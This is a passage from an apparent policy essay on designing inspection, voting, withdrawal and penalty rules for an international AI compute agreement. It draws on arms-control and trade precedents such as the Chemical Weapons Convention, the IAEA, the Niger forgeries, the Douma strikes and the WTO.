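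Waiting periods need to vary with the danger. For missing chips, the inspectorate could calculate how long they would take to reach the threshold and set the deadline at a fraction of that time. At one tenth, Country A would have a year to explain 800 chips under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but less than four days under 10<sup>24</sup>. A political body might reasonably cap the first period at a month or two. The calculation depends on knowing how many chips are missing, so credible evidence of a larger hidden stock would have to shorten the deadline. The rule would prevent a government from claiming an emergency when, by the inspectorate's figures, there is plenty of time.

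During snapback in 2025, the 30-day waiting period gave Iran a reason to negotiate. It signed the Cairo agreement with Grossi on the thirteenth day, but the Europeans judged this insufficient. A waiting period is most useful if the accuser states at the start what would resolve its complaint, because otherwise it can keep raising its demands until the time runs out.

A state that leaves an agreement should lose the right to trigger its penalties. Resolution 2231 created an unnecessary argument by listing the participants by name. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving rights to "a State Party" and describing a state that has withdrawn as a non-party. But withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state could still take protective actions against others. That right should end on the day a state gives notice of withdrawal, since another party can bring any genuine complaint.

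Barring every state that has itself broken the rules, as Russia and China's objection to the Europeans implies, would be riskier, because an accused state could then block its accuser by making an accusation in return. Barring only states with a formal non-compliance finding against them would avoid this, but a state with a minor finding might then be unable to report a much worse violation by its neighbour.

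Withdrawal is harder to control. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must remove its large groups of AI chips from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, and other parties may still take protective actions against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found. They also mention a stronger option, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. Either measure would make it difficult for a state to leave in order to race ahead on AI. But neither country seems likely to join an agreement on such terms, and a state that left for an honest reason and kept its chips would give its rivals a new justification for attacking it.

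A narrower clause could let a wronged party suspend only the obligations that correspond to the breach. If the political body found that Country A had carried out a forbidden training run, Country B could carry out one of the same size, under inspection, and the rest of the agreement would survive. This would remove the excuse for leaving the whole agreement. The clause suits AI less well if the training runs are dangerous, because Country B's response would add a second dangerous model. The parties would then do better to respond with penalties and keep the limits in place.

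Proportionality rules work best when a government has to commit itself in advance. The public statement in the MIRI draft would be valuable because anyone could compare the promised targets and stopping conditions with what the acting state did. The draft weakens this safeguard by letting the state delay the statement for security reasons, and a state that secretly sabotages a data centre may never publish one. Hendrycks and Khoja note that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, but nobody can review whether it was proportionate if no government admits to it.

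A later review can embarrass or punish a government that abused the rules, but it cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or the deaths of its staff. If the Executive Council decided such reviews by consensus, as it decides on inspections, the United States or China could also block any finding against itself. The 1924 reform put the review before the penalty and gave it to three people from outside the dispute. An AI agreement could also require review before every serious measure. Eight days for an appeal and perhaps a week for a ruling would take about a sixth of the 96 days that Country A's cluster needs, and its chips could stay switched off while the arbitrators decided.

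## Who may accuse and who decides: rules that limit abuse

Under snapback, a government that accused Iran of a serious breach also decided whether there had been one. Most inspection treaties separate these roles. Any member may accuse, inspectors collect the facts, and a council of governments votes. How much this protects an innocent country depends on how many governments must agree, what they are voting on, and what happens if most of them abstain.

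### One accusation under three rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the Executive Council 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41 governments, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

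The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1996), by contrast, would allow an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council voted for it within 96 hours. Again, neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. The accuser would have to base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, lawfully gathered technical intelligence, or both, and the accused would have 72 hours to explain. Nobody has used this procedure, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

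The IAEA's Board of Governors votes on whether a country has broken its obligations, but not on whether to inspect it. Under the agency's statute, two thirds of the Board must be present, and a majority of those voting decides, not counting abstentions. Three governments voted against the June 2025 resolution on Iran, so four votes in favour would have been enough to pass it if everyone else had abstained. The statute's voting rules don't bar the accuser or the accused from taking part.

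Suppose Country B accuses Country A of running the 800 missing chips in a secret hall, and each council has to vote. To isolate the effect of the rules, assume that governments vote purely out of friendship, that neither country has a seat, and that 35% of members abstain. In the first case, Country A is innocent but Country B is well connected, so 40% of members side with Country B and 25% with Country A. In the second, Country A is guilty but has powerful friends, so 45% side with Country A and 20% with Country B.

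| Rule | Country A innocent, accuser well connected | Country A guilty, with powerful friends |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: 31 of 41 votes to stop an inspection | 10 votes to stop it: inspection goes ahead | 18 votes to stop it: inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban: 30 of 51 votes to approve an inspection | 20 votes to approve it: no inspection | 10 votes to approve it: no inspection |
| IAEA: majority of those voting, 35 seats | 14 to 9: breach found | 7 to 16: no breach found |

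The chemical weapons rule lets inspectors into the hall in both versions, which favours the accuser. The test-ban rule favours the accused, since it keeps inspectors out in both. The IAEA's rule favours whichever side has more committed supporters. Here it lets a false accusation succeed and a real violation go unpunished, both of which a good rule should prevent.

The IAEA does better than this in practice because its Board votes on what inspectors have reported and some governments follow the evidence. If a finding needed two thirds of the whole Board, or 24 votes, Country B's 14 friends could not condemn an innocent Country A, but the well-founded finding against Iran in 2025, which had only 19 votes, would also have failed. So would the referral of September 2026, which had 23.

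An inspection usually does less harm than a finding of breach, so it makes sense to require less agreement for it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes, slightly fewer than the 34 needed for other decisions of substance, which would include whether a country had broken the treaty. Stopping an inspection is harder than refusing one. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of all the members votes to stop them.

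### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the rule for these inspections strongly favours accusers. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at its base at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States has accused several other countries, but neither requested an inspection.

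On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have asked for an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017. They found none of the chemicals on the convention's lists in their samples and saw nothing inconsistent with the convention.

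Those visits were weak evidence of innocence. Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first one, after asking for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see the whole site. Chlorine also isn't on the convention's lists, because it has many civilian uses. A challenge inspection would have required only 12 hours' notice, so Greengarden has a good case that the three governments did not use a better way to find out what was in the building.

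This was one of the four signs of a pretext, but the other three are weaker. The targets matched the complaint, and the three governments stopped after one night. The chemical attack was real, and OPCW investigators later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine. An inspection might have settled the question about Barzah, but it would not have achieved the three governments' stated aims of punishing the attack and preventing another.

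Other features of the procedure probably deter accusers. An accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim it has been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. It can also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. A government that only wants an explanation can instead ask for one through the Council, and the other country must reply within ten days.

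In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria's patron was Russia, which could not have stopped an inspection with its vote alone. But a government that requested one would have had to confront Russia and might still have gained nothing.

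### Penalties for abuse

States can be penalized for abusing the right to request an inspection under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. After a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council reviews whether the request was abusive and, if it was, considers whether the accusing state should pay some of the cost. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose the right to request inspections or to sit on that treaty's Executive Council.

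No council has ever imposed any of these penalties. This doesn't show that they deter abuse, because governments have made no honest requests either. The financial penalty looks too small to matter to a rich country that could cripple a competitor. Losing a Council seat would hurt more, particularly for a government that expects others to accuse it.

Penalties also have to spare accusers who are honestly mistaken. If a country is penalized whenever inspectors find nothing, it will report only the violations it can already prove, even though inspections are meant to investigate the ones it can't. A council should therefore look for signs of bad faith before penalizing an accuser, such as withholding evidence against its own claim or repeating a complaint that inspectors had already resolved.

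A larger gap is that the penalties apply only to governments that use the procedure. Country B's president can accuse Country A on television, and even bomb it, without filing a request that could be penalized as abusive. Harsher penalties would make bypassing the procedure more attractive. An AI agreement could narrow the gap by requiring a member that publicly accuses another of a breach to file a request within, say, ten days, and recording failure to file as a breach in itself. A determined government could still make accusations without filing, but other countries could see that it had refused to have its claim tested.

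### The trade rule against judging one's own case

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further and forbids its members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. Under Article 23 of its dispute rules, members shall "not make a determination to the effect that a violation has occurred" except through the WTO's own procedure. This resembles the first clause proposed earlier for an AI agreement, under which a party's own assessment of a breach has no legal effect.

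A panel of experts rules on the complaint, and either side can appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. If the accused loses, it gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it does not comply, the winner can ask the members for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. They must grant it unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse, so the loser cannot block it. If the loser objects to the amount, an arbitrator checks that the retaliation is equivalent to the harm. The winner must stop retaliating once the violation ends.

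In theory, the panel should reject a false accusation however many allies the accuser has, and a guilty country's allies cannot block the response. Snapback also removed the veto, but it required no independent ruling before the penalty and had no way to adjust the penalty to fit the breach.

The early record was fairly good. The European Union challenged Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets American officials act against foreign trade practices, arguing that it required them to act unilaterally. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* reports that the United States was ultimately found to be complying with its obligations. The WTO panel considered, among other issues, the difference between a law that requires officials to break the rules and one that only allows them to. It relied on American assurances that officials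 would wait for WTO rulings before declaring a violation.

The rule failed in a harder case in 2018. The United States used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods without permission, arguing that WTO agreements did not cover most of the practices it objected to. China retaliated, also without permission. A panel ruled against the American tariffs in 2020, but the ruling never took effect. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

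The two countries that set the rule aside are also the two that matter most for AI. Their dispute suggests that a ban on judging one's own case can restrain a powerful state while the stakes are moderate and the tribunal works, but that the state may disable the tribunal when it expects to lose. Part of this was avoidable, because appointments to the Appellate Body needed every member's consent and had no fallback. By contrast, if the two sides can't agree on an arbitrator to set the deadline for compliance, the WTO's Director-General appoints one within ten days. An AI agreement should have a similar fallback for appointing every judge it relies on.

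It would also have to be much faster. The WTO's rules allow about 15 months to reach a ruling and set a deadline for compliance, up to 15 more months to comply, and about two months to settle the retaliation. In those 32 months, Country A's declared cluster could complete ten training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An arbitrator can estimate a trade loss in money, but there is no agreed way to measure how far ahead a forbidden model has put its owner.

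### Keeping the facts apart from the verdict

Under the chemical weapons procedure, inspectors report what they found and how much access they had. The Council then considers whether there was a breach, whether the accuser's request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The Council would therefore examine Country B's conduct as accuser at the same meeting as Country A's. The IAEA's statute separates fact-finding from judgement less clearly, because it requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance", and they must judge whether there was a breach to do so.

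The separation protects inspectors from pressure to reach a verdict and gives other governments a factual record to compare with an accuser's claims. But it doesn't prevent a council from voting against the facts. Under the IAEA's rule, Country B's 14 friends could still outvote Country A's nine even if inspectors found no forbidden training.

AI makes it harder to separate technical findings from the political decision, because the same chips have permitted and forbidden uses. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, inspectors may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. If they answer that question, they are making the political decision. An agreement can limit this by having inspectors count things such as chips, operations and network connections, and leaving the council to decide what the numbers mean.

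Regular assessments of every country would also give an accuser less control over when its rival comes under scrutiny. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how IAEA staff reach conclusions about national nuclear programmes roughly once a year by comparing what a country reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. An AI verification body could similarly compare Country A's reported chip inventory with an inspector's count and shipping records. It could check a tip from Country B against that evidence without needing a vote. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body could demand them.

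Claims about what a rival's chips are computing deserve more doubt than claims about its buildings, which satellites can photograph. An agreement could specify what evidence an inspection request must contain, as the test-ban treaty does. If Country B claims to know from secret sources what a model in Country A is learning, it should also have to provide evidence that inspectors can check, such as details of the building's electricity supply.

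When Country A and Country B dispute the facts, a mixed technical panel might help. Each country could name one specialist, and the inspectorate could draw three more by lot from countries allied with neither. The two nominees would make sure that the other three heard both sides' best arguments, but could not outvote them. The test-ban treaty lets inspectors attach differing observations to a report. The panel should let its members do the same, so that nobody can present a three-to-two vote as certainty.

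Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing private data. If the panel repeated part of a disputed training run there, neither country could easily claim that the other had tampered with the result. Finding three neutral specialists may be harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Country A could also refuse to give the panel anything to examine, so the panel protects better against a false accusation than against a real violation.

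### Consequences that need no vote

If an agreement defines each breach and its consequence in advance, a council has less to decide. The staged responses suggested earlier, from extra counts to a pause in training, could begin automatically once unexplained chip-hours exceeded a stated number. Allies of Country A or Country B could not then use a council vote to cancel the extra counts or turn them into an embargo. But the inspectors would become more powerful, because their figure alone would trigger the penalty. Country A would therefore need a quick appeal to the panel before any response more serious than extra counts took effect.

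Fixed definitions would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work. The test-ban treaty has a faster procedure for technical changes, under which a recommended change is approved if no government objects within 90 days. Even then, the change could take about a year, because it must first be evaluated and takes effect only 180 days after approval. If any government objects, the recommended change goes to a full conference, which must approve it by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority. An AI agreement would need a faster way to update its numbers, but that would also let a hostile majority tighten a limit to just below what a particular rival was doing.

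Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting some inspections start without an accuser. A new organisation would run a permanent monitoring network that collects data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with any data operators volunteer. An unexplained anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would then have to reveal its intelligence or confront a great power, and a violator's patron would have no accuser to intimidate.

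Their evidence comes from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They worked on it during a two-day research event in April 2026. They report three main findings:

- Mechanisms in treaties between two countries used inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 4.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% in treaties among many countries.
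- All ten clauses protecting national monitoring, such as satellites, from interference came from treaties between two countries. So did all seven bans on concealment.
- Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

These figures give reasonable support to a permanent inspectorate with continuous monitoring, but they are based on small numbers. With 99 mechanisms in total, 4.9% of those in two-country treaties can be no more than four. Even among treaties with many members, slightly less than half the cases had institutional inspectors. The counts also measure what governments agreed to, not what worked. None of the three findings tests automatic triggers. The argument for those rests on the disuse of challenge inspections, which may also be because governments don't want intrusive inspections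 to happen easily.

Suppose an inspection is triggered when Country A's unexplained computing reaches a tenth of the 69 million chip-hours needed for a forbidden run. The original 6,000 missing chips would reach that level in 48 days, and the remaining 800 in about a year. Country B would have no say in the timing. In the earlier example with 48 false alarms a year, inspectors would travel almost every week. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would reduce the false alarms to about one a year.

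False data can still set off an automatic trigger. A country that exports chips could overstate its shipments to a rival, making chips appear to be missing from the rival's inventory. Counting a delivery only when the buyer confirms it would prevent this, but a dishonest buyer could then hide chips and deny receiving them. Sensors can also be wrong or sabotaged. The trigger would at least lead to an inspection rather than a finding of a violation, so an innocent country could show that the chips had never arrived.

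A real violator can avoid the trigger by staying just below the agreed level or by using chips hidden from the network. Occasional random inspections would make the first option riskier. Only a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service is likely to reveal hidden chips, so some government will still have to make an accusation. Under the proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments could still request inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how sensitive the triggers should be.

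### Vetoes and the two largest AI powers

Most of the world's advanced AI computing is in the United States and China, so the cases that matter most would involve one or both of them. The IAEA's Board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and an AI council would probably send its most serious cases there too. Both countries have a veto, and neither would let the Security Council authorise sanctions against itself. The agreement could still be used to establish what had happened, but the response to a breach by either country would come mainly from individual governments.

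Control of the chip supply would make penalties very uneven. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes that only countries with regulation certified by an international AI agency should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. That would give the agency a strong, nonviolent penalty.

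The penalty would fall hardest on countries that import all their chips. A false finding could end such a country's AI industry, while even a true finding would do little harm to the United States and its allies, which control much of the supply. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than competing national ones. If both proposals went ahead, members of the joint project would lead the field and have a commercial interest in findings against everyone else. They should have no vote on cutting off a competitor's chip supply, for the same reason that an accuser has no vote on a challenge inspection.

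Existing treaties offer a compromise for powers that may be unwilling to join an agreement without a veto. The IAEA reserves ten seats on its Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The test-ban treaty fills at least a third of each region's seats partly on the basis of nuclear capabilities. Powerful countries therefore almost always have a seat, but none can block a decision alone. An AI council could reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and still exclude them from votes on their own cases.

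The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither can block a challenge inspection on its own. But in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. An AI agreement would probably face similar laws. If a country refuses an inspection under such a law, inspectors should record the refusal in their report, much as chemical weapons inspectors must already assess access and cooperation. The council could treat the refusal as a breach of the duty to give access, but not as proof of a forbidden training run.

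## Whether inspectors make a false case easier or harder to build

Voting rules and penalties for false accusers matter little to a government that can find a pretext without inspectors. On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army began conquering Manchuria. A League of Nations commission concluded a year later that Japan had not acted in legitimate self-defence, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League.

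Defenders of inspections can fairly say that a government that wants to attack will always find an excuse, with or without inspectors. Without inspectors, other governments would lose the people best placed to check that excuse. Later cases support this argument where an accusation was simply false. They support it less where a government exaggerated something true, such as Iraq's failure to account for its anthrax, because the government took its material from the inspectors' own reports.

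### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service, apparently Italy's, sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of lightly processed uranium ore. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what looked like the paperwork. The State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them for months. In its 2005 report, a US commission on the intelligence failures over Iraq called this a "major failure".

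On 19 December the State Department accused Iraq of leaving its "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" out of the weapons declaration that resolution 1441 required. Such an omission could count towards a further material breach, but an honest declaration would not have protected Iraq from the charge, because it would not have mentioned a purchase that never happened.

The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence that Iraq had tried to obtain uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the United States took 47 days to hand it over. Meanwhile, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence for this claim but never published it.

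The IAEA took 27 days to tell the Americans that the documents were forgeries. Its staff compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found forged signatures, faulty letterheads and wrong official titles. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded.

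ElBaradei also disputed the claim that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he reported that inspectors had traced the design to measurements taken from imported rockets before 1987, and that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges.

Specialists at the US Department of Energy had already reached a similar view. The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and Iraq's order was enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, more than any country secretly building a bomb had ever operated. Other American analysts took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a nuclear purpose, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version. They also dismissed evidence that the tubes were for rockets as an Iraqi cover story. The commission concluded that the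 nuclear theory had become impossible to disprove in some offices, because analysts counted evidence both for and against it as support.

### Why the invasion went ahead

On 11 March the CIA conceded the point about the forgeries in a short paper, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), which stayed secret until 2019. Five days later Vice President Dick Cheney told Meet the Press (2003), an American television programme, that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". He argued that the IAEA had consistently missed or underestimated Saddam Hussein's nuclear work.

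Cheney's criticism of the IAEA had some basis. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agency or the United States had suspected. Powell made the same point to the Security Council on 7 March, according to the United Nations (2003). But the agency's past mistakes were not evidence that the forged contract was genuine, and anyone could check its date against a calendar. In September, Cheney acknowledged that he had been wrong to claim before the war that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons", the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

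The IAEA's findings came twelve days before the invasion, when troops were already in place, and undermined only the nuclear part of the case. Powell had left the uranium claim out of his speech in February, and the legal argument for war rested on Iraq's failure to cooperate, so the forgeries did not affect it.

Cheney's answers suggest a more basic reason. When the interviewer asked what Saddam could do to stop the war, Cheney said he was "hard-put to specify" anything credible. He argued that even complete disarmament would not be enough, because Saddam would rebuild his weapons once the world stopped paying attention. Saddam would also have to leave the country. Inspectors could establish whether Iraq had disarmed, but they could not satisfy the demand that Saddam leave.

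In a later interview about Iran, excerpted by Iran Watch as *Meet the Press Interview with Dick Cheney, US Vice President (Excerpts)*, Cheney relied on evidence from "an international body that I think most people wouldn't question". The interviewer reminded him that he had rejected ElBaradei's findings on Iraq. A government can dismiss inspectors' findings when it disagrees with them and cite them when it agrees, and the inspectors' reputation makes its case more persuasive when it cites them.

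Exposing the forgeries still had some value. The IAEA's work forced the CIA to deal with the matter, and the CIA withdrew its three reports in April. Governments on the Security Council knew before the war that some of the evidence was false, and Britain and the United States never won a majority for a second resolution. No one can say how much the IAEA contributed to that failure, because most of the governments that opposed the war had done so before 7 March.

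### Bombing Syria before the inspectors reached Douma

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at Syria without waiting for the inspectors. The OPCW deployed a fact-finding team to Damascus the same day (OPCW, 2018). Syria and Russia condemned the refusal to wait, according to Euronews (2018). The team continued its work but could not enter Douma until 21 April, two weeks after the chemical attack there, for security reasons.

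The OPCW published interim results on 6 July. Laboratories had found no nerve agents or their breakdown products in samples from the site or from alleged victims. Middle East Eye's *Chlorine used in Syria's Douma, but no evidence of nerve agents* notes that the laboratories did find chlorinated chemicals at two locations. On the day of the strikes, American officials had said they had significant information pointing to both chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. The inspectors' results therefore contradicted the American claim about sarin but were consistent with the claim about chlorine.

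Waiting for these results would have delayed the strikes by twelve weeks. The results also wouldn't have identified who was responsible, the most important question for a government planning a reprisal, because the team's mandate was only to establish whether someone had used toxic chemicals. Syrian authorities and Russian military police, who helped arrange security for the team's visits, also had an interest in the outcome. These are reasonable grounds for acting sooner, but they don't excuse claiming more than the evidence showed. The three governments would have lost little by saying only that they were confident of a chemical attack and suspected sarin.

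The governments relied on their own evidence rather than using inspectors as cover, so the OPCW could neither lend them authority nor restrain them. Its later work let everyone else separate the accurate part of the accusation from the part that laboratories could not confirm.

### The Ukrainian laboratories

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories show what a dispute looks like without one. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March it announced that its military had found evidence of American-funded biological weapons work there, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) recounts. Russia had complained about American biological activities abroad for years, but this supposed discovery came too late to have caused the invasion. NATO and the G7 warned that Russia might also cite the allegations to justify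 using chemical or biological weapons itself.

Russia then tried both of the convention's procedures for complaints. Under Article V, a member can ask for a formal meeting to discuss a problem. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, classified the positions of the 90 states that attended one in September 2022. Apart from Ukraine and the United States, the accused, they divided as follows:

| Position | States |
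|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure or its questions | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Took no side but supported the convention | 12 |
| Made no public statement | 25 |

Even Russia's closest partners avoided saying there had been a violation. Russia's evidence included an American patent, microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and American funding for the laboratories. Most of this could have an innocent explanation. The American funding, for example, came from a programme to reduce biological threats.

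In October Russia became the first member to use Article VI, which allows a member to take a complaint to the Security Council. It submitted a 310-page dossier with the same information and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States, investigate and report within 28 days.

On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the commission, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. Ireland and Albania abstained even though they found nothing credible in what Russia had presented, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). Among the other abstaining members, Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation,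 and Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution about its own complaint.

The Council therefore blocked a badly designed investigation, but governments had to judge the dossier themselves. A UN official could say only that the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Several governments argued for a permanent verification system. Inspectors from such a system might have visited the laboratories, checked their collections and given hesitant governments a neutral account, as the IAEA did with the Niger documents. Russia would probably have rejected an unfavourable result. But it faced no penalty under the existing rules for making the complaint and, as Lentzos points out, could file another at any time.

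### A nuclear test too small to identify

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which is setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its shock waves. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, he made the accusation immediately after mentioning President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

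The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, responded the same day. It said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time, but could reliably recognise only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the lack of a detection in rejecting the charge, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

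On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75, based on a station in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected "two very small seismic events" twelve seconds apart at about that time, and published coordinates for them about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below 500 tonnes, and the organisation said it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

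The network's data therefore support the American claim that something shook the ground, but they do not show whether it was a bomb, so they are also consistent with China's denial. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on 17 February, no other government had confirmed the allegation, though it matched earlier speculation by independent experts.

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that China accused the United States of "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing". The timing gives some reason for suspicion, since Trump announced that the United States would resume testing before it publicly accused China of a test. But he had already cited other countries' testing as his reason in October, and officials may have sincerely believed the intelligence behind the accusation. China's reply is also weakened by its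 failure to comment on the seismic events, which VCDNP (2026) points out.

Inspectors might have examined the area for signs of an explosion, but the test-ban treaty is still not in force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so both are partly responsible for the lack of a way to settle their dispute. By 2026, any evidence would also have been more than five years old.

### What a council's approval is worth

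Inspectors can restrain a government only if it cares how others react to their findings. Political scientists have studied the related question of why powerful states ask for the Security Council's approval when they can fight without it.

Alexander Thompson's *Channels of Power* (2009) examines American policy towards Iraq from the Gulf War to the 2003 invasion. He argues that the Security Council's approval carries information. Because its members have different interests, their agreement to a war gives foreign leaders some reason to think the attacker's aims are limited, and foreign publics some reason to think the war is justified. Approval can also bring large financial support. The Council approved the 1991 war, and other countries paid about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost. The United States paid most of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not approved. But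 the two wars differed in many other ways, and a study of one country's dealings with Iraq can't isolate the effect of approval.

Erik Voeten argued in a 2005 article that governments see the Security Council as a pact among the major powers rather than a neutral judge of law or morality. Its approval reassures them that a powerful state is staying within limits the others accept. If the state acts without approval, they take it as a warning that it may not respect those limits. Voeten's argument is mainly theoretical, and he does not estimate how much approval is worth.

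In a 2004 article, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied how the American public's approval of the president changed during military disputes between 1945 and 2001. The UN Security Council's support raised the president's approval rating by up to nine percentage points, while endorsements from regional organisations had no significant effect. The Council has endorsed few American uses of force, so a handful of disputes could strongly influence the result. Presidents may also seek its support mainly for causes that are already popular. The estimate does not measure the effect of the Council refusing a president's request for support.

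A refusal can weaken the case for an attack for the same reason that approval strengthens it. Suppose a foreign public thinks a proposed attack is equally likely to be justified or unjustified, and a council approves 80% of justified attacks and 20% of unjustified ones. The public should then be 80% confident that the attack is justified if the council approves it, and 20% confident if the council refuses. If the council approved everything, the public's confidence should stay at 50% after an approval.

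Now suppose the public believes that hostile members would block 60% of justified attacks and 90% of unjustified ones. An approval would still raise its confidence that an attack is justified to 80%, but a refusal would lower it only to 40%. In March 2003, British ministers therefore had a reason to make the Council's refusal look like French obstruction. Britain and the United States also avoided a formal defeat by abandoning their draft resolution before a vote.

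Lack of support from the UN Security Council sometimes makes a war harder to fight. On 1 March 2003, a proposal to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey fell three votes short in the Turkish parliament. Opponents objected to the lack of a UN mandate, among other things, and the war was deeply unpopular in Turkey. The United States invaded without a major force from the north. But the American president's approval rating in Gallup's polls still rose from 58% to 71% when the war began. The Council's refusal is therefore unlikely to deter a government that can fight alone, has its own public's support, and thinks waiting would be more dangerous than acting.

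### Crises that ended quietly

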